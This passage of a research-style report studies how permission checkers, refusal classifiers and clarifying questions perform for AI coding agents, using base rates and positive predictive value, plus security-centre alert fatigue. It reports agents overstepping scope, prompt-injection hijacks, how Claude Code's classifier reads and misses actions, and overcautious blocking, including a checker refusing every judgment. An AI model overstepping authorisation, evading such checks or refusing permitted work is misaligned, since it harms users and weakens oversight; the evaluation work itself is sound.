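| Job cancellation | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) | 0.36 |
| Branch cleanup | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.03 |
| Service restart | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | −0.08 |
| Stored-file cleanup | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | −0.18 |

Stored-file cleanup accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, so the overall miss rate mostly reflects that one task. The J values for the last two tasks are unreliable because each depends on a group of only four actions.

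Auto mode allows some routine kinds of action without a check, so more than a third of the 253 actions never went to the classifier. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so J is still about zero. The good result on job cancellation shrinks when unchecked actions are excluded. In that task, 42 actions went unchecked, and 40 of them happened to be safe. Among the rest, the classifier blocked 15 of 30 unsafe actions and 6 of 17 safe ones, which gives a J of 0.15 and means that more than half of its apparent skill came from safe actions it never saw.

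The classifier blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it did not get better at distinguishing unsafe actions from safe ones. Between the low-risk and high-risk prompts, the share of unsafe actions it blocked rose from 12% to 25%, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%. The overall benefit was small. The same model completed 32.8% of the tasks correctly and safely in auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks, a difference of four tasks.

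These results come from one model, with one run per prompt, on constructed tasks that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. This makes the cases unusually hard, which changes the measured accuracy (called the spectrum effect in medicine). Anthropic's own miss rate of 17% comes from actions in real use, so it isn't comparable with these results.

The labels are also uncertain. A human checked 50 of them and agreed with the judge model on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%. However, the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels, which this test doesn't cover.

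### Stating what the agent may change

The classifier may not have been able to infer which targets were on the list of permitted targets. In the broadest version of the job task, the user drops the word "my" and asks about "the stale jobs", but the list still includes only the user's own jobs.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues examined this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code) and recorded every action that went to each agent's permission checker. To label the actions, they used code to compare the targets with the reference answers, rather than relying on a model as judge.

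Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. The figures were 93% and 10% for Codex's checker, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code's. For each checker, the difference between how often it blocked out-of-scope actions and how often it blocked authorised ones was not statistically significant. This result matches AmPermBench's and extends it to two other products.

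The researchers then looked for the rule that each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. In 132 cases, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools. In one task, for instance, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets, and the reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files. A checker could look up who owns each file and still not know whether the user wanted to delete only their own. A careful colleague might hesitate before deleting someone else's files, so the approvals can still be faulted, but lowering the threshold for blocking would not supply the missing rule.

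To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request. It named the environment, the owner and the piece of software that the task covered (for branches, it named the protected branches instead of the software). They then sent the same recorded actions to the same checkers again, with and without the sentence:

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked | J |
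|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | −0.09 → 0.90 |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | −0.02 → 0.71–0.77 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | −0.09 → 0.78 |

Codex's result is a range because the researchers ran its test on out-of-scope actions twice. The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because a checker doesn't always make the same decision on the same action. For example, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions.

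Both error rates fell in all three agents, so the checkers had become better at telling which actions to block and were not just blocking more. The overall block rate would not show this improvement. For Claude Code, that rate fell from about 39% of actions to 30%, which could look like a loss of safety even though the miss rate fell from 67% to 8%.

Replacing Claude Code's checker with a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, appeared to make it safer, as misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, where it is supposed to reason about an action before deciding, and Claude Code treats a refusal to judge as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, blocks rose from 23 to 134. Stronger checkers for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions than the originals.

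A rule is useful only if the checker can tell whether an action breaks it. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same checking procedure. When given the rule but not the earlier outputs, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations. Adding the outputs reduced this to 4%. Without the rule, adding the outputs did not reduce misses across the four tasks.

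In one run with the added sentence, Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In its stated reasons, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. The moderate risk rating therefore sometimes outweighed the missing permission.

The added sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with it, they proposed no action that the researchers labelled out of scope. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

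This is a best case because the researchers took the sentences from the reference answers. Real users may give incomplete or mistaken rules, which the study didn't test. They often give no rules at all, though an agent that notices the gap can ask about it.

### What a good pause contains

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe how an agent should stop when it isn't ready to act. It should hold back the next action without abandoning the task, name the condition that hasn't been met, and keep a record of the pause. Then it should take a specific step to resolve the problem. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

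- In a *specification gap*, the agent lacks information that the action requires. If a company has two employees named Sarah and a manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", the agent should ask which one.
- In a *verification gap*, the agent can't confirm the state of the system, such as whether a server has restarted. It should make one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person.
- In an *authority gap*, nobody has approved a step with serious consequences. The agent should describe the exact step and ask for approval.

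Agents are scored on three measures together. The *safety rate* is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stops. The *usability rate* is the share of safe scenarios in which it completes the task without unnecessary friction. The *informed refusal rate* is the share of stops in which the agent names the missing condition. Asking the user a question counts as a correct stop in a hazardous scenario, but as a usability failure if the user has already given the answer.

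GPT-4o's results show why the first two measures should be read together. The model stopped in 53% of 120 hazardous scenarios and completed 79% of 24 safe ones when prompted to work efficiently and without delay. The researchers then prompted it instead to avoid guessing and to check that users wanted sensitive operations. Its safety rate rose to 83%, but it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, even though the users had explicitly approved them. J fell from 0.33 to −0.13.

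Software that checked for missing information and approval before each tool call gave much better results, with a safety rate of 90% and a usability rate of 92%. But that version's prompt also told GPT-4o not to ask again once a user had confirmed an action, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the software.

### Where a refusal rate puts a question

UnderSpecBench, from July 2026, shows what happens to an agent's questions when a tester counts only refusals. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 prompts for 69 operations tasks, varying how clearly each prompt stated the action, the target and the possible consequences. All the requests were legitimate. The table shows how the runs ended. "Overstepped" means the agent changed the wrong thing or more than it should have, and "deferred" means it stopped with only an analysis, a plan or a trial run.

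| Agent and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

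The top and bottom rows have the same refusal rate, 0.0%. Claude Code with Haiku asked a question in almost half of its runs, while OpenCode with DeepSeek hardly ever asked and overstepped far more often. If a tester counts questions as compliance, both appear to comply with every request. If the tester counts questions as refusals, Claude Code appears to refuse 44.5% of legitimate requests. DeepSeek also had the most safe successes because it acted most often. Scoring stopped at the agent's final message, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of Claude Code's questions would have led to a success.

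Even a judge with a separate category for questions can mistake them for refusals. Ji and colleagues used a language model to classify the runs in which the agent took no action, and a person relabelled 100 of them. The model had labelled 20 of these replies as refusals, but the person labelled six of those 20 as questions. Overall agreement was still high, with a kappa of 0.86, because refusals were a small part of the sample.

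Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but not consistently more often when the action was vague. Greater danger hardly changed how often they acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs with contained operations and 64.0% of runs with operations on shared or production systems. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't reveal a missing fact. Guessing the target rarely led to a safe success. When agents acted, 8.6% of runs were safe successes if the target was least clear, compared with 67.9% if it was fully named.

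Tests of task completion can also count a correct pause as a failure. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, had a language model play 44 users who rephrased 74 web tasks in their own words. Some asked to see a draft before the agent sent anything. The original scoring software required a finished submission, so it failed agents that stopped where the user had asked. Such stops made up 138 of the 343 cases in which an agent scored worse on a rephrased action task than on the original.

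### Do the questions help?

Questions can recover much of what a vague request loses, at least when the user knows the answer. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that leading models could complete. They then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. These are the results for tasks that require a variety of tools, where success means passing at least one of three attempts:

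| Model | One piece missing, no questions | With questions | Two pieces missing, no questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |

All three models had scored 100% on the complete tasks, partly because the researchers selected tasks that all three could solve. The simulated user knew which information was missing and answered only questions about it. Pu and colleagues also divide the improvement by the number of questions, and by this measure GPT-5.2 asked too many while the Gemini models asked too few.

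PersonaCUABench reports less favourable results. Among its nine models, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 53.5% of the rephrased action tasks and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%. Across all models, only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to the task's requirements. Not all of the 53% were wasted, since agents often asked for confirmation when the user had requested a review.

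When an agent asked about a requirement missing from the request, it then met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks and 10 of 33 on information-finding tasks. Agents met the same information-finding requirements 61% of the time when the original request stated them, so even a relevant question did not fully make up for the omission.

Li and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. This added an average of 9.5 steps per task. The model's completion score on rephrased requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be chance. On action tasks with complete instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the five tasks that went from success to failure, the simulated user had replied with a new condition, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed it. An unnecessary question can therefore cause a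 task to fail, but real users may invent fewer conditions, so the drop in score probably overstates the harm.

Other experiments suggest that which questions an agent asks matters more than how many. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so the extra questions may not be the cause of GPT-5.2's lower success rate. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that as agents asked more questions, performance often levelled off or declined while the burden on users increased.

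### How to score a question

Asking also has a true positive rate, the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asks, and a false positive rate, the share of complete tasks on which it asks. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes a method of training agents to ask, reports a rate of asking on vague instructions (85.6%) and an accuracy across vague and complete ones (84.0%). Methods that asked about equally often on vague instructions could differ substantially in accuracy.

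An agent can ask at the right time but ask a bad question, so *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) measures what share of an agent's questions were the right ones, and what share were right and also led to progress. Both figures leave out the times when the agent should have asked but didn't, so an agent that asks one excellent question in 100 tasks gets a perfect score. They need to appear next to the true and false positive rates. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) adds a measure of questions that couldn't help distinguish between the user's possible meanings. Its measure of overhead mostly counts the text the model produces, which is a poor guide to the user's time.

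Whether a particular question is worth asking depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let *g* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *H* the harm if it is wrong, *r* the probability that asking will correct a wrong guess, and *q* the cost of the question. Asking is better than guessing when

*r* × (1 − *g*) × *H* > *q*

Suppose an agent is 95% sure which branch to delete, and a mistake would take three hours to repair. If asking the user would correct a wrong guess 70% of the time, it saves an average of 6.3 minutes of repair, so it is worthwhile even if it takes the user two minutes. If the mistake would take only a minute to undo, the agent should go ahead without asking. In either case, a refusal would leave the whole task undone.

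The cost *q* also depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each agent can ask, search existing records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Searching spares the person an interruption but is less likely to succeed after each failure. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%.

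In this model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. Which question the person should answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking each one separately doesn't give the best order. Wang and colleagues developed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, however many questions they have already handled.

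## Deployment records: how rare malicious requests are and what a refusal then means

Whoever builds a safety test largely decides how many of its cases are harmful. In AmPermBench, more than half of the agent's actions were unsafe, so even blocking actions at random would have been right more often than not. Harmful cases are much rarer in everyday use, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of refusals that block legitimate requests.

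### Positive predictive value

A person looking at a refusal needs to know how likely the refused case was to be harmful. This probability is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the reverse of the TPR.

With *p* for the base rate, the refusal rate *R* is the sum of the correct refusals, *p* × TPR, and the false ones, (1 − *p*) × FPR. Dividing the correct refusals by this sum gives

PPV = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

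This is Bayes' rule.

System A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones. On a test where half the requests are harmful, its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its refusals that are of harmful requests, is 90%. If only 1% of requests are harmful, its PPV is 8%, and 11 of every 12 refusals are of legitimate requests.

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (TPR / FPR)

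A refusal multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by the *likelihood ratio*, TPR/FPR. System A has a ratio of 9, so most of its refusals are correct only if more than one request in ten is harmful.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

People tend to ignore *p* when they judge how much an alarm means, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that monitors computers for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

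The main example is a small site with a few dozen computers that together write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. Even if the software detects every intrusion, its false positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are.

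The detection rate matters much less. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, lowering detection from 100% to 70% reduces the PPV only from 66% to 58%. The absence of an alarm is almost always correct, but software that never raised an alarm would also be correct for about 99.998% of the records.

Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. With ten times as many intrusions and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, five out of six alarms would still be false.

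### How auto mode checks an action

The same problem applies to the permission classifier in Claude Code. Anthropic described its design in March 2026, when auto mode was an alternative to asking users to approve each action. Users nearly always approved. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check, and so do edits to files in the user's project, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

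The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and protects the classifier from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. But it also means the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

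Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Employees' actions blocked (FPR) | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

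In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

### What a block means at different base rates

Putting these error rates into the formula for PPV shows how likely a blocked action is to be a bad one:

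| Share of actions that are bad | PPV, first stage alone | PPV, both stages | Actions blocked, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92% | 99.5% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% | 0.48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.41% |

The block rate hardly changes between the last two rows, but the chance that a block is correct falls from about one in six to one in fifty. When bad actions are this rare, the block rate is close to the false positive rate, so an operator can't use it to work out how many bad actions there were.

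The second stage multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 19, from 11 to just over 200. Youden's J doesn't reflect this improvement and is slightly higher for the first stage alone, at 0.85 compared with 0.83. If 100 of 100,000 actions are bad, adding the second stage lets through about ten more bad actions and prevents about 8,100 wrongful blocks. This is worthwhile unless a miss is nearly 800 times as bad as a wrongful block.

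A classifier with a low PPV can still be useful. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the full pipeline makes about five wrongful blocks for every correct one. A wrongful block usually makes the agent retry once, which is worth it to stop the deletion of a production database. Repeated blocks are more disruptive. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user, or ends the session if it is running unattended.

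### How firm the error rates are

Nine misses in 52 cases is a miss rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. This uncertainty has little effect on the PPV. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the PPV is 19% with a 9% miss rate and 15% with a 30% miss rate. The uncertainty matters much more for estimating how many bad actions get through.

The choice of cases is a bigger concern because the 52 actions came only from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, which is a form of verification bias. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this test set, so its 6.6% miss rate is probably an underestimate.

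The FPR of 0.4% means about 40 blocked actions in 10,000. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that those 40 were harmless, or whether the 10,000 include actions that normally skip the classifier. If they do, the FPR among the actions the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.

The block rate puts an upper limit on how common overeager actions were. *R* is at least *p* × TPR, so *p* is at most *R*/TPR. If the pipeline blocked 0.4% of all the employees' actions and catches 83% of overeager ones, at most about one action in 200 was overeager. The 68% in the table assumes one in 100, so it is probably too high for this group. If one action in 1,000 was overeager, about eight of the 40 supposed false positives were correct blocks.

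All of these figures concern mistakes by the agent. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps while trying to help, it misunderstands what an action will affect, an attacker hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The list doesn't include malicious users. The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, and a malicious user would authorise the harmful actions they requested.

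In newer results, published in August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands that researchers had planted in coding sessions, a miss rate of 11%. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to judge than a vague instruction to tidy up. On artificial attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, changes to the classifier lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't publish a new false positive rate alongside these results, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier blocking more often in general. The main change gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, so it may also have become better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

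Anthropic also reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". False positives alone could explain the figure. If the false positive rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

### What production refusal rates reveal

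Classifiers that screen chatbot conversations offer a rare public measurement from live traffic. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for jailbreaks aimed at getting it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a *shadow deployment*, meaning the classifier's results did not affect the replies. The classifier flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Its first stage passed about 5.5% of queries to the second, which cleared about 99% of them.

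Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of queries refused, which includes any correct refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two definitions give nearly the same rate if real attempts to build weapons are extremely rare. For instance, if one query in 100,000 is such an attempt and the classifier catches 90% of them, about 98% of the queries it refuses are harmless.

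That base rate is only an example, but the flag rate does set a ceiling. If the classifier catches at least half of the requests it is meant to catch, they can make up no more than one query in 1,000. The flag rate sets no floor, because false positives could account for every flag. The PPV could therefore be almost anything:

| Share of queries that are harmful | Refusals that are correct, if the classifier catches 90% |
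|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

A flag rate also reflects the threshold that the developer chose. For several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. They chose that percentage, so it doesn't measure how many of those users meant harm. Two systems set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries, so the same setting can produce different refusal rates when the traffic or the classifier changes.

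Comparisons over time also need care. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. When it announced those classifiers, it described the increase on traffic from Claude.ai's free and Pro users as not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, and their version refused 0.073% of production queries. Against that baseline, the drop would be about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused slightly fewer queries than the final one, but the final one was harder to jailbreak and took much less compute to run.

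### Why the true rate of malicious requests stays uncertain

The base-rate problem also distorts estimates of malicious use made by labelling logged conversations. Suppose that ten of 100,000 conversations are malicious and a model with a false positive rate of 1% labels them all. It will mark about 1,000 harmless conversations as malicious, so the estimate will be about 100 times too high. People could check every flagged conversation, but they would still miss any malicious ones the model hadn't flagged, and they couldn't always tell a criminal from a hired tester.

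The number of accounts a provider bans for misuse doesn't show what share of requests are malicious. It depends on how hard the provider looked and what it forbids, and one banned account may have sent a single bad request or thousands. Calculating that share would also require the total number of accounts and how many good and bad requests each one sent.

The rate of an agent's mistakes also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, and errors are independent, about 2.6% of 26-action sessions contain at least one overeager action. For its August results, Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allowed their data to be used. Among those, it reported serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. These percentages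 are closer to the flagging system's positive predictive value than to a base rate for all sessions.

Base rates also differ between products. The security firm Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. With no permission checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If one task in 1,000 exposed the agent to such an attack, about one task in a million would end in a hijack for Anthropic's models, compared with one in 5,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Making an agent safer can lower its classifier's PPV, the share of blocks that are correct. A classifier with the same error rates on both would have a far lower PPV on Anthropic's models because there would be far fewer real hijacks to catch.

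An average over all users can also hide a much higher flag rate in one field. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and the Constitutional Classifiers flagged only those queries, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% in those fields. Cunningham and colleagues found that their first-stage method, a probe of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, flagged more benign scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. In cybersecurity, the base rate also depends on what the provider counts as malicious, since attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. A company that sells an agent to security firms should expect many requests that look like attacks but few that are malicious.

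An attack can change the base rate within hours. When Anthropic had people try to break the final system, they made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. One attacker working at that pace for a 40-hour week would send about 4,600 malicious requests. On a service with a million legitimate requests a week, that one account would raise the base rate to about one in 220. Attackers also learn which requests get through, so the TPR is likely to fall as the base rate rises. A provider therefore needs separate PPVs for ordinary weeks and weeks with an attack.

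### Benchmarks with too many harmful cases

The share of harmful cases in benchmarks is far higher than these rates. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 417 harmful prompts and 417 benign ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of software for detecting hijacked or abnormal agent behaviour in records of tool calls. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, between 16% and 86% were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share.

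A balanced test set is a sensible way to estimate true and false positive rates, since a realistic one would need a huge number of cases to include enough harmful ones. But its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, doesn't carry over to real use. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector with a seemingly good area under the ROC curve of 0.88. On their test pool, about half of which was attacks, its error rates give a PPV of 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same error rates would give a PPV of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the PPV would be 0.4%.

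PPV also depends on how difficult the legitimate sessions are. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its PPV would be 11.7% if all the other sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult. An operator whose users often make unusual but legitimate requests should therefore expect more false alerts than it would predict from the base rate alone.

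A better model can raise the PPV and still leave most flags false. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's goal. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of benign ones on the AgentDojo benchmark, which would give a PPV of 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged slightly fewer hijacked sessions (88.3%) but only 3.8% of benign ones, which would raise the PPV to 32% at the same attack rate. As in Axelsson's example, the gain came from fewer false alarms.

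The same gap between tests and real use appears outside safety. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested software that looks for invented references in scientific papers. Between 54% and 62% of the references in its two public test sets were bad. An audit of 4,841 papers accepted at a major AI conference found invented references in only 53. If each paper had 40 references and each of those 53 had one invented reference, about one reference in 3,700 would be invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the bad references in the benchmark and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the good ones. With the same error rates on the conference papers, it would raise about 640 false flags for every true one.

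Low error rates are also hard to demonstrate with a small test. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about 15% of flagged sessions would be attacks. As a rule of thumb, no false alarms in *n* harmless cases gives 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a system meets Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

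## Alert fatigue in security operations centres and among people who approve agents' actions

When harmful cases are rare, most flags concern legitimate activity. In many systems a person has to decide what to do about each flag, and people who review many false alarms in a row tend to pay less attention to the next one. This decline in attention is called *alert fatigue*, and much of the research on it comes from computer security.

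A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical division of labour. Tier 1 analysts check alerts as they arrive and pass on the ones they can't resolve. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems an attack has affected, and may block traffic or deactivate an account. In large organisations, higher tiers search for hidden threats and test the defences. Tier 1 work is the most similar to approving an agent's actions, since both consist of quick decisions about a stream of mostly harmless events.

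*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A centre has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what it can tolerate. Measuring them separately helps because an analyst who decides carelessly can still clear the whole queue.

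### 115 million alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has a security team of nine. Its monitoring software raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and nearly 25,000 a day from December 2020, when the second part of the data begins.

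By then, an automatic system was handling 45% of the alerts, for instance by blocking the address that had caused them. That left about 13,800 a day. If all nine people had spent eight hours every day on these alone, they would have had 19 seconds for each one.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
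| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even the 0.01% comes almost entirely from one incident. In November 2021, an attacker got into a database through an account that had no password, then used the machine to scan other computers and guess their passwords. This set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts that came from successful attacks. The other successful attacks in that period produced 13 alerts, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts.

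The first alert came after the break-in, at 3:44 a.m., when the compromised machine started scanning. An analyst cut the machine off at 7:11.

The centre confirmed 11 successful attacks over the four years, and the network alerts missed four of them. Account owners noticed two of those, and the centre learned of the other two from other people or tools. In three of the four, the attacker had used someone's account to do something inconspicuous, such as copying a little data or sending a few phishing e-mails. The alerts therefore detected seven of the 11 attacks, or 64%, but the real rate is probably lower because the list includes only attacks that somebody discovered.

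These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from software on individual computers. A company with a strict firewall could have a very different mix of alerts.

### Benign triggers and dual-use requests

A *benign trigger* is an alert in which a rule correctly matches the activity it was written to find, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. At the Illinois centre, 2.7 million of them came from outside security firms that were testing its defences or auditing it. Others came from the centre's own scheduled scans. (The category also includes 2.6 million notices about logging failures, which don't resemble attacks at all, so fewer than 49% of the alerts were innocent lookalikes.)

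Benign triggers resemble dual-use requests, because a hired tester probes a network in the same way as a criminal. The centre recognised the testers by checking their addresses against a list of firms it had hired. An agent also needs this kind of outside record when a request is ambiguous.

Such records are often incomplete. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking system and had never documented. The blocking system was designed to act only on high-confidence patterns, but about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers.

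Benign triggers also make it hard to say how accurate the alerts were. The share of correct alerts is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, 27% if failed attacks count too, and at least 76% if every correct match counts. The dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* raised the same problem.

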